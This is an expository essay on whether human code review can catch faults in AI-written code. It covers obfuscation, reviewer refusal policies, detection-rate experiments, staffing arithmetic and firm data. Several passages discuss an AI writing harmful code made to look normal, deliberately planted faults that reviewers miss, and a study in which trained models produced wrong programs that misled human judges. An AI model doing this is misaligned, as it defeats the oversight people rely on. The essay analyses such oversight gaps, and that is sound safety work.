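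Early attempts to build indistinguishability obfuscation relied on new mathematical assumptions, several of which other researchers then broke. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction that relies on four assumptions with long histories in other areas of cryptography. It works for circuits, which are programs reduced to a fixed network of "and", "or" and "not" operations. Each assumption is that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. One, learning with errors, assumes that no efficient algorithm given a random table of numbers *A* can tell *sA* + *e* from random numbers, where *s* is a secret list of numbers and *e* is a list of small random errors. The other three concern a type of mathematical group used in encryption, a problem similar to learning with errors but with rare, large errors, and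 very simple generators of random-looking bits.

Nobody has proved these assumptions, and researchers are still testing them. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some versions of learning with errors in which the numbers have extra structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better quantum attack on the unstructured version, which Jain and colleagues use, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream system of this kind. A large quantum computer would in any case break the assumption about groups, so the construction protects only against readers without one.

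Programmers can write any circuit in Python as a long list of lines such as `c = a and not b`. Suppose one version of `late_fee` calculates each fee with a formula and another of the same size looks it up in a table. After obfuscation, a reader could understand every line and run the program on any loan. But if the four assumptions hold, no efficient reader, human or machine, could tell which method the programmer had used. By itself, the guarantee applies only to hiding how a program works, because the definition compares programs that behave identically.

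The construction is too slow to use in practice. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls its running time "literally galactic" and puts it above λ¹⁰, where λ is a measure of security that cryptographers usually set to at least 100. With λ at 100, that is more than 10²⁰ steps, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. He adds that faster methods exist but rest on less certain assumptions, and that researchers may yet make the rigorous ones much faster.

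### What reviewers can refuse

Barak and colleagues call it an overgeneralisation to conclude from results like Rice's that the only useful thing anyone can do with a program is run it. Rice ruled out a method that gives a correct yes or no for every program, but not one that sometimes returns "cannot tell". For example, a checker could approve only programs in which every loop has a fixed limit and no line can open borrowers' files. Every program it approved would stop and leave the files alone, but it would also reject many harmless programs.

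Reviewers can reject code when they cannot tell what it will do. A reviewer who receives `explore` can ask why a function about whole numbers needs to publish borrowers' records, and reject it until the author removes that line. She doesn't have to settle the Collatz conjecture first. The author then has to show that the code is safe. Authors usually know why a loop ends or why an action is safe, and can restructure the code to make the reason obvious. If the code can't be made simple, the author can supply a machine-checked proof.

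The same policy deals with obfuscation. Barak and colleagues reprint a winner of the 1998 International Obfuscated C Code Contest, a Morse code translator written as a dense block of symbols. It is valid C, but a reviewer can reject it without understanding it. An obfuscated circuit would look just as strange and be far longer. To get harmful code past such a reviewer, an AI system would have to write code that looked normal.

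Rejecting code that can't be verified from its source alone can mean giving up a lot of speed. The simplest way to check the Collatz conjecture is a loop that tries every number in turn, like the one in `explore`. Angeltveit's Rust program is only about 340 lines long, yet it tries fewer than one number in a thousand, because several mathematical results let it skip the rest. For instance, any number that leaves a remainder of 2, 4, 5 or 8 when divided by 9 lies on the path of a smaller number, which the search has already covered. On similar graphics cards, his method is about 50 times as fast as Barina's, which was itself much faster than the simple loop. A reviewer who wanted that speed would have to check the mathematics as well as the Rust.

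Some refusals also make software less useful. A limit of 100 steps would make `explore` stop on every input, but it would stop before 27 reaches 1, which takes 111 steps. A ban on endless loops would rule out web servers, which wait for requests until someone shuts them down, so a reviewer might require only that the server finish handling each request. Neural networks are harder to accommodate. The code that runs one can be a few lines of multiplication and addition, while the network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. A strict reviewer would have to reject most software that recognises speech or drafts text.

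A team that accepted these drawbacks would still have to review large amounts of ordinary-looking code. Reviewers would have to decide whether each function is plainly written and safe, and `add_item` looks plain to most people who read it. A million lines divided into 20-line functions would require 50,000 such decisions. If reviewers wrongly approved one function in a thousand, the program would contain 50 functions they should have rejected, plus any faults that arise only when sound functions work together.

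## How many faults human reviewers find

The error rate of one function in a thousand was only an assumption. The true rate is hard to observe in everyday work because nobody can count the faults that everyone missed. Researchers therefore give people code with known faults, often ones they planted, and count how many of the faults people report. Oertel and colleagues and Kaufman and Murali ran experiments of this kind, but their participants knew that their job was to judge a few lines. A reviewer at work usually faces a longer change and has other things to think about.

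### Security faults in a realistic change

In a study published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. The application had seven known vulnerabilities (faults an attacker could exploit), and no developer found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist, so they may have found more partly because they were more willing to report suspected faults.

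Later experiments used something closer to an ordinary pull request. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security. For 80 participants, the code built a database query from text supplied by the user, which can let an outsider insert commands. This fault, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks, and 52 of the 80 found it.

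The other 66 participants received a function that calculates what an employee must pay for extra days of holiday by multiplying the number of days by a price. The function does not reject negative numbers, so an employee could enter one and the company would owe them money. Only 14 of the 66 noticed the fault. Every line is legible, and the function gives the right answer for any sensible request. To find the missing check, a reader has to think of an input that does not appear in the code.

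The researchers then told everyone who had missed the security fault that the code contained one, without saying where or what kind, and let them look again. Another 20 people found it, but 60 of the 146 never did. Some of them had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the security fault.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested the effect of such a hint by giving it to some reviewers from the start. They asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that registered new users on a website. The code had two faults. It wrote users' personal details and password data to a log file whenever the database reported an error, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers told 117 of the reviewers to look for security problems and gave the other 33 no special instructions.

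| Fault | Found without any mention of security | Found after a mention of security |
|---|---|---|
| Database query open to outsiders' commands | 65% of 80 people | 81% of the same people, after a second look |
| Negative number of holiday days | 21% of 66 people | 32% of the same people, after a second look |
| Private details written to a log | 3% of 33 people | 46% of 117 other people |
| Weak scrambling of passwords | 21% of 33 people | 62% of 117 other people |

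The 2022 paper reports that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a fault, but this figure is a ratio of odds, so the percentages give a better idea of the effect. The effect was large for both faults, though more than half of the instructed reviewers still missed the log fault.

Of the 117, 35 also received a checklist of 22 security questions, and 41 received a checklist of seven that the researchers had written for this change. Neither checklist significantly improved detection. Although the shorter list covered both faults, 22 of the 41 who had it missed the fault in the log.

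Participants' explanations suggest that they missed faults partly because they weren't looking for them. Several uninstructed reviewers said they had been reading for structure or readability. One assumed that there would be "some separate security assessment". Others lacked knowledge that they couldn't have got from the code. Someone who doesn't know that MD5 is weak can understand every line that uses it and see nothing wrong. In other research, developers report that their companies expect them to check security during reviews but don't train them to do it.

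Years of experience did not predict who found the faults in either experiment. In the holiday experiment, people did better if they had reviewed code often in the past year and if they usually thought about security while writing their own. In the registration experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the log fault. Two security engineers who tried out the registration code beforehand found both faults before reading the checklist. Two people are too few to establish a rate, but their result fits the others, and knowing about the particular kind of fault seems to matter more than years of experience.

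These percentages could be too low or too high for real reviews. The participants were volunteers who earned a five-dollar donation to charity, faced no consequences if the code failed, and had no colleagues to ask. On the other hand, the code was short and everything needed to see each fault was on the screen, whereas many faults in a large program depend on code in other files.

Older research was on a slower and more formal kind of review. In 1976 Michael Fagan introduced code inspection, which included a meeting where reviewers went through the code together. Researchers later tested whether checklists improved inspections. Braz and colleagues describe one experiment in which students with a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms. Three others found no significant difference, though in two of those the reviewers checked written requirements instead of code. Most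 organisations have since dropped the meetings, and reviewers now comment separately, in their own time. Braz and colleagues warn that findings about inspections don't easily apply to this newer kind of review.

Evidence from working projects is mixed. Braz and colleagues (2021) cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security faults. They also cite work on Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, that contradicted earlier evidence of this benefit. Only about 1% of review comments in Chromium concerned possible security flaws. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* cites research on other projects in which only about 15% of the changes resulting from code review corrected what the code did. Most of the rest made the code easier to maintain, for example by improving its structure or documentation.

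### When reviewers believe that an AI wrote the code

People wrote all the code in these security experiments. Reviewers might be more careful with an AI system's work, and many companies tell them to be. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* tested this in 2026 with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all of this code too, before the release of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers falsely labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

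Participants' eyes rested longer on the labelled code, except when the passage was very short or simple. The label added about five seconds (a third) to the time people spent on one six-line passage, and 15 seconds (60%) to the time they spent on a 25-line passage. The jumps between resting points stayed the same length. The researchers treat short jumps as a sign of careful, line-by-line reading, so they concluded that people had taken longer without being more thorough.

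That conclusion is debatable. A reviewer who looks at the same words for longer may be thinking harder about them, and the researchers cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. They planted faults in the files but did not measure who found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped. Participants may also have spent some of that time reading the prompt, which only the labelled passages had. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, some to check that the AI had done what the author asked and others as an explanation of the code.

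A label may also change what reviewers look for. In the interviews, twelve participants said they had looked for different things in the labelled code, but they disagreed about what. A test manager expected more logical errors in human code and more quality problems in AI code, and so paid more attention to quality. A developer who trusted AI less concentrated on the logic. Either could miss faults they did not expect. In an earlier eye-tracking study that the researchers cite, people shifted their attention from the code to its tests when they believed that a machine had written a change. This would be a poor strategy if the tests had the same gaps as the code.

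Labels about human authors have similar effects. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked 37 students to review six repairs to a Java program that draws charts. The researchers labelled each repair as the work of a senior or junior developer and as high or low priority. The author's supposed seniority changed where the students looked but made no significant difference to their performance, although a study of this size could miss a small effect. Students rated the high-priority repairs as better, even though the researchers had controlled for quality. The students did not think either label had influenced them.

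### Wrong programs that pass the reviewer's tests

Wen and colleagues had students judge programs written by an AI model. The researchers could check the students' verdicts against an average of 34 tests per problem, most of which the students never saw. On problems where the model's program was wrong both before and after the model was trained, the students caught 70.4% of the earlier programs and 52.1% of the later ones.

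Nine of the ten reviewers made more mistakes on the later programs, though the reviewers had not become careless. They spent slightly longer on these programs, 558 seconds against 540 for the earlier ones, and wrote slightly more tests for them, with more variety. They also earned more for correct verdicts.

The difference came from how the programs failed. A wrong program from the earlier model usually failed the first test a student wrote, but some wrong programs from the later model passed all three to five of the student's tests. In one example, the later model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The later model's programs were also less clearly divided into parts, so students relied more on running them and less on following their logic.

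Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of wrong output. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the wrong programs in this experiment.

Other researchers have since questioned whether ordinary training would produce such programs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training cut off roughly a third of the programming problems partway through, so the model may have lacked information it needed. The training also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

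Chandna and his co-authors repeated one of the paper's question-answering experiments with a newer model and the full texts. This time, training raised the model's accuracy to 72%, and it no longer learned to earn higher rewards for wrong answers. They did not repeat the programming experiment or any of the work with human judges. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that popular training software often shortens texts in this way and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

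This criticism weakens the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people, but it matters less for assessing how well the students judged the programs. They approved nearly half of the incorrect later programs, whatever made those programs hard to judge.

### How many faults there are to find

If reviewers miss a given share of faults, the harm depends on how many faults the code contains. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025, since updated to June 2026) examined 126 studies and found that faults were widespread. The studies most often reported code that did the wrong thing or was unstable. The survey spans six years of rapid change, so its older figures are of little use for judging current systems. One such figure comes from a study that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code written by an early version of GitHub Copilot.

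Its account of which faults are hard to diagnose may be less dated. Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found syntax errors the easiest to fix. The hard cases included misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and unusual inputs that the code did not handle. The negative number of holiday days is an example of the last kind. As models stop making the easy mistakes, the harder ones will probably make up a larger share.

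Another way to estimate the fault rate is to ask maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a shared project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this with AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. That estimate allows for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. Maintainers can also reject code that works, for instance because it is badly designed.

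More recent agents still fall short on harder work. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a test by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Experienced maintainers write the grading criteria. Some are blocking criteria, which cover anything a maintainer would treat as a hard stop during review, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, about the original version. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and any other solution is scored on a weighted list of criteria. At the launch in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with an average of 45.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

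These averages limit the share of solutions that could have had blocking faults, though they are not pass rates. No solution can score more than 100%, so for the average to be 45.5%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must have met every blocking criterion. At most 54.5% therefore contained something that would have stopped a merge. The true share is probably lower, since few of the remaining solutions are likely to have been perfect. For everyday changes it is probably lower still, because Cognition chose demanding tasks.

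The fault rate in the Bun translation looks very different. Sumner's 19 known faults in just over a million lines come to about one per 53,000 lines. That figure excludes any undiscovered faults, and a translation with so many tests is an unusually favourable case. A single fault rate for AI-written code would hide this variation.

### From single faults to whole programs

Suppose a code change contains ten faults and a reviewer has a 50% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. She will find five on average, and the chance that she finds all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024.

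A second reviewer with the same ability, working separately, raises the chance of finding all ten faults to about 5.6%. Both reviewers miss a given fault a quarter of the time, so together they catch each one with probability 0.75 and all ten with probability 0.75¹⁰. Three reviewers would find all ten 26% of the time, and eight would be needed to raise the chance above 95%.

The same arithmetic applies to the 2013 study, in which none of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. If developers had a 50% chance of finding each one, only one in 128 would find them all, so probably none of the 30 would. At 70%, about one in 12 would, or two or three of the 30. The average developer's detection rate was therefore probably below 70%, assuming the seven vulnerabilities were about equally hard to find.

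However, faults usually vary in difficulty, which makes extra reviewers less useful. In the extreme case, every reviewer finds the same five of the ten faults and nobody finds the other five. Each reviewer still finds half, but a hundred reviewers together find no more than a single reviewer does. Likewise, adding a second reviewer who misses exactly the same faults as the first doesn't raise the chance of finding all ten.

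Real faults lie somewhere between these cases. At the detection rates in the holiday experiment, three randomly chosen reviewers would have a better than 95% chance that at least one of them finds the SQL injection. It would take 13 reviewers to have the same chance of catching the negative number of days. It may take even more if the reviewers come from the same team, because they often share training and assumptions.

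Telling reviewers what to look for can help far more than adding reviewers. Only one of the 33 uninstructed people in the registration experiment found the log fault. At that rate, it would take about 100 uninstructed people for a 95% chance that at least one would notice it, compared with five instructed people. The figure of 100 is very uncertain because it is based on a single success. But someone has to know which kind of fault to warn about, and a warning can narrow people's attention. In the holiday experiment, none of the people who missed the ordinary bug the first time reported it when they looked again for a security fault.

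Even a mediocre reviewer is good at recognising a very faulty change. If a change has ten faults and the reviewer has an even chance of catching each, she will find at least one 99.9% of the time and can send the change back. But once the author has repaired all but one of the faults, the reviewer has only an even chance of catching the last one before she approves the change.

The share of approved changes that are faulty therefore depends on how often the author makes serious faults, as well as on how many the reviewer catches. Suppose that 50 of every 100 changes contain one serious fault, and that a reviewer catches half of these faults and never rejects sound code. She approves 50 sound changes and 25 faulty ones, so a third of what she approves is faulty. If only 10 of the 100 changes are faulty, she approves 90 sound changes and 5 faulty ones, and the share falls to about 5%.

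If one in 100 functions in a program of 50,000 had a fault and reviewers missed half of the faulty ones, 250 would get through, five times as many as an error rate of one in 1,000 would allow. If all the faults were as hard to notice as the negative number of holiday days, nearly 400 would get through.

All these estimates concern accidental faults. Someone who plants a fault deliberately can choose one that reviewers tend to miss, so reviewers would probably catch it less often than these rates suggest, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would help less than it does with accidental faults.

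## How review time and staffing limit what gets checked

Detection rates apply only to code that somebody reads. Coding agents have cut the time it takes to write code far more than the time it takes people to read it. A team without enough reviewers has to read faster, read less or use software to check some of the code.

### How many reviewers a million lines would need

A simple formula gives the number of people needed to read a body of code by a deadline:

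reviewers = (lines × readers per line) ÷ (lines per hour × review hours per day × days)

If only one person reads each line, reviewing a million lines of code at 200 lines an hour takes 5,000 hours. At four hours of review a day, that is 1,250 working days, or about five years for one reviewer. A company would need 63 reviewers to finish in 20 working days. Different assumptions would give very different results.

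| Change to the example | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 63 |
| 400 lines an hour | 32 |
| 100 lines an hour | 125 |
| Six hours of review a day | 42 |
| Two hours of review a day | 125 |
| Two readers for each line | 125 |
| Five days to finish | 250 |
| 400 lines an hour, six hours a day | 21 |
| Two readers, 100 lines an hour, two hours a day | 500 |

The number of reviewers needed per line depends on which faults the company wants to catch. In the holiday experiment, about 13 reviewers would give a 95% chance that at least one notices the missing check for negative numbers. Having 13 reviewers read each of the million lines would require 813 people.

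A large company could probably find 63 reviewers for a one-time review. At $100 an hour, 5,000 hours of reading would cost half a million dollars, which may be a reasonable price for checking an important system. The cost is harder to sustain when agents keep writing code. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI produced about a million lines in five months. At the rates in the example, reading each line once in that time would have taken about 12 reviewers, and the team never had more than seven engineers.

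The rate of 200 lines an hour comes from research on code that people wrote. In 2006 SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, published a study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers who read quickly tended to find fewer faults per thousand lines. SmartBear advised reviewers to stay below 500 lines an hour, and preferably below 300, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied programs from a training course in which developers reviewed their own work. They found that developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the faults.

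Neither study firmly establishes the figure of 200. SmartBear had a product to sell, and nobody knew how many faults the Cisco code contained, so some of the quick reviews may have found few faults because the code had few. In the training course, people reviewed short programs they had written themselves. Both studies support the claim that people miss more when they read faster, but neither gives a reliable rate for someone reviewing code that an agent wrote. Four hours of review a day also looks ambitious, because following SmartBear's advice about breaks would split it into at least three sittings.

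### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every reviewer can start reviewing immediately. If each of them spends the first five of the 20 days learning the system, only 15 days remain for review, and the company needs 84 people instead of 63.

It also assumes that nobody has to reread anything. If reviewers send back 30% of the lines they read in every round, and the author rewrites those lines for the next round, total reading rises by 43%. Together with the five days of learning, this brings the number of reviewers to 120.

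More reviewers also need more coordination. A group of 63 people has 1,953 possible pairs, and a group of 120 has 7,140. Most pairs will never need to talk, but someone has to work out which ones do, for example because one person's code relies on a guarantee that only the other can check.

Interactions between files are probably the largest omission. The 2,188 files in the Bun translation form about 2.4 million pairs. If a manager divided the files randomly among 63 reviewers, more than 98% of the pairs would be split between two people. Spending a minute on each pair would take about 40,000 hours, eight times as long as reading the code. Most pairs are unrelated, and a sensible manager would give related files to the same person. Clear statements of what each part does reduce the work further, but a reviewer still can't know in advance that a pair is harmless.

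In other ways, the formula overstates the work. Reviewers can move quickly through repetitive code, and a team may decide that only a tenth of its program, such as the parts that handle payments or personal data, needs a full reading. Seven people would need 20 days to read that tenth, but the rest of the program could still contain harmful code. In the library program, someone who reviewed only the fee calculation would miss anything harmful in `record`.

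### One company's response to three times as many changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

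Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
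| A substantive review, with at least one written comment by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent approval, without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

People reviewed more pull requests even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 by April 2026. If we apply the shares in the table to those totals, the number with a substantive review rose from 39 to about 65, and the number with a silent approval rose from 50 to about 155. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. These figures are rough because the periods behind the shares and the totals may not match exactly.

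The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they silently approved roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer read nothing, since a careful reader may find nothing to criticise, but the additional changes were probably not all faultless.

Reading time alone may not explain why people commented so little. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month before the target and 44.3 in April 2026, and the median size grew from 35 lines to 61. At 200 lines an hour, a colleague would have needed about 4 hours to read one developer's monthly output before the target and 13.5 hours in April 2026, if every change had been of median size. The true figures are higher, perhaps much higher, because a few very long changes add many lines without affecting the median. Even so, the company might have been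 able to read most of its ordinary changes if each developer had spent about two working days a month on review. Each developer would also have had to switch between 44 changes and recall enough about the system to judge each one.

Review did not become faster either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive review took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, it fell again in 2026, but only because more of them received no human comments. He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled pull requests with others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and drew about 9% more human comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision.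 Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through after an AI review and an automatic approval.

### Why steady reverts do not show that quality held

Developers usually revert, or undo, a change because it caused trouble. If weaker review had let many more faults through, the share of pull requests that were reverts might have risen. At this company it fell slightly. Developers who had merged an AI-written change were also no more likely to follow it within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say they cannot rule out other harms.

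Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. A function that accepts a negative number of holiday days causes no trouble until an employee enters one, and the company may then take months to find out why it owes that employee money. Security faults can stay hidden for longer. People who read less code also find fewer of its faults, so weaker review could lead to fewer reverts even as faults increase.

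Developers can also leave a faulty change in place and repair it with a new one, which is often easier once other code depends on that change. A study by He and colleagues estimates that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had risen to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 2.1 times for new features. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

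The number of problems can grow even when the share of pull requests that are reverted holds steady or falls. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier number while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so the reverted share fell, but users may still have encountered more faults. The company also decided which changes to label as AI-written. If people gave agents the safer tasks, those changes would need fewer reverts for that reason alone. The records did not cover outages or how hard the code was to maintain.

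Other evidence is mixed. Scientific American quotes an expert who says that people who use more AI are more likely to roll back changes already in live systems. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, a 2026 paper on managing AI-assisted development, cites data from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams. In that data, teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% more time on review and had 9% more bugs. These sources count different events, and a company can have more rollbacks without more reverts in its code.

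### Firms that moved people into review

Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that other firms responded by reviewing more. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compares firms before and after they adopted AI tools, using records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. Woodruff (2026) describes the results of the paper's November 2026 version in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

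After firms adopted coding agents, they produced 44% more lines of code and 35.7% more pull requests. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers wrote 38.6% more comments per change. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms spent 22.7% less labour on coding and 43.4% more on review.

Review labour therefore grew almost exactly as fast as the number of lines, so these firms seem to have given each line about as much human attention as before. The company that He and colleagues studied gave each change much less. The size of the increase may explain the difference. A firm whose pull requests rise by a third can move some people from writing to reviewing, but a firm whose pull requests triple would have to move most of its staff.

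Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to AI by approving changes without real scrutiny, but he withdrew that claim after reading the paper. He still has two reservations. The data come from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering work, and firms that buy such software may be more disciplined than most. Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in bug reports per developer, but bug reports are a poor guide to serious failures. One of their 21 interviewees described outages caused by AI-written changes, after which the interviewee's company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-written code.

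The extra code led to a much smaller increase in finished work. Firms marked 13.7% more tasks as resolved, a result Chen and Stratton call borderline. An earlier version of the study, which Jellyfish summarised, covered 500 companies and found no significant rise in the number of features they shipped.

Hiring would not quickly solve the problem. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. If a firm hired 63 new reviewers, they could read the language but would not know how the rest of the system depended on each part. Until they learned this, they would take up the time of colleagues who already knew it.

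AI review tools have not removed the shortage either. According to Woodruff, 79.1% of the firms had adopted them, yet people still did most of the reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a survey at a large multinational company in which developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. That is only a correlation, and developers with the most to review may have been the most eager to try the tools.

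Firms have a strong reason to reduce review work. Chen and Stratton used their model to project software output up to 2031. Output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its present speed, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Five-year projections like these are very uncertain, but a manager who believes even half of the difference will want faster approvals. Woodruff points out that a chart of approval times looks the same whether the times fell because reviewers got better tools and smaller changes or because they stopped reading the code.

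### Code written and software released

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looks for a bottleneck by following code from the first line to the finished product, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, then compares how the two groups' output changed. The table gives its estimates for developers who use all three kinds of tool in the study: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

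| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Seventeen times as much code led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions. AI makes the early stages much more productive, but people still do most of the work at the later ones.

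The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions. For example, a taxi firm with ten drivers gains nothing from an eleventh car. At one or above, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues found that their data fit an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is much closer to zero than to one.

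For a single stage, the model gives the following result. If the supply of code rises by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the stage rises by a factor of

(θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution and θ is the percentage by which output rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by about 26%, which is the most that any amount of code can add. If σ were 1 instead, doubling the code would raise output by 41%, multiplying it by ten would raise output by 216%, and there would be no upper limit. The full model has several such stages, and part of the gain is lost at each.

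According to this model, a company with plenty of code gains more from speeding up review than from writing more code. But the model assumes that AI-written code is useless until a person has reviewed it, unless AI has taken over a stage completely, so it can't be used to determine whether people do review the code or whether review improves it. The company that He and colleagues studied merged about a third of its pull requests without human review.

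Other causes could explain part of the pattern. AI systems may write longer code for the same purpose, which would inflate line counts. Developers may use AI to start experiments they never meant to release. The data come mainly from public projects and largely miss companies' internal software. A shortage of users may also matter. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them.

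### How the choice of measure changes the trend

Studies of public projects have reached different conclusions about whether people are checking more or less of the code that agents write. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests on GitHub, including many that agents had written. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Together, these projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests in each quarter studied. The table compares the two papers' results with those from the company with the productivity target.

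| Setting | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Pull requests without human review | 11% | 32% by April 2026 |
| Public GitHub projects | Merged agent-written pull requests without human review | over 50% in mid-2025 | about 14% by early 2026 |
| AI projects, no detected AI use | Merged pull requests that another person formally reviewed | about 80% in early 2024 | about 80% by mid-2026 |
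| AI projects, accounts that submit changes in bulk | Merged pull requests that another person formally reviewed | about 50% in early 2024 | below 30% by mid-2026 |
| AI projects, no detected AI use | Human comments per 1,000 lines, with early 2024 as 100 | 100 | 46 by mid-2026 |
| AI projects, detected AI use | Human comments per 1,000 lines, with early 2024 as 100 | 100 | 36 by mid-2026 |

The first two rows show opposite trends, but the company's figure includes every pull request, while the GitHub figure includes only those by agents. In mid-2025, agents that could write a whole pull request were new, and many early users may have been experimenting on their own projects. As agents spread to established projects, their work would have become subject to the review rules already in place there. In that case, the unreviewed share could fall even if no individual project became stricter about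 review.

Agarwal and colleagues found that, for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agent-written pull requests therefore get less independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as a reviewer.

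Suppose we have 100 agent-written changes and 100 human-written ones, with numbers close to these. Nobody reviews 15 of the agent's changes, only the developer who started the agent looks at 40, and someone else reviews 45. Among the human-written changes, nobody reviews 15, only the author looks at 20, and someone else reviews 65. If we count the agent as the author, the developer who started it is an independent reviewer, so 85 of the agent's changes get independent review, compared with 65 of the human-written ones. If we count that developer as the author, only 45 of the agent's changes do.

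GitHub's rule on required approvals follows the second view, for good reason. A developer who asks an agent to add a late fee knows what she meant, so she can spot a misunderstanding when she reads the code. But if she forgot to mention what should happen to books returned on a public holiday, she is likely to forget it again during the review.

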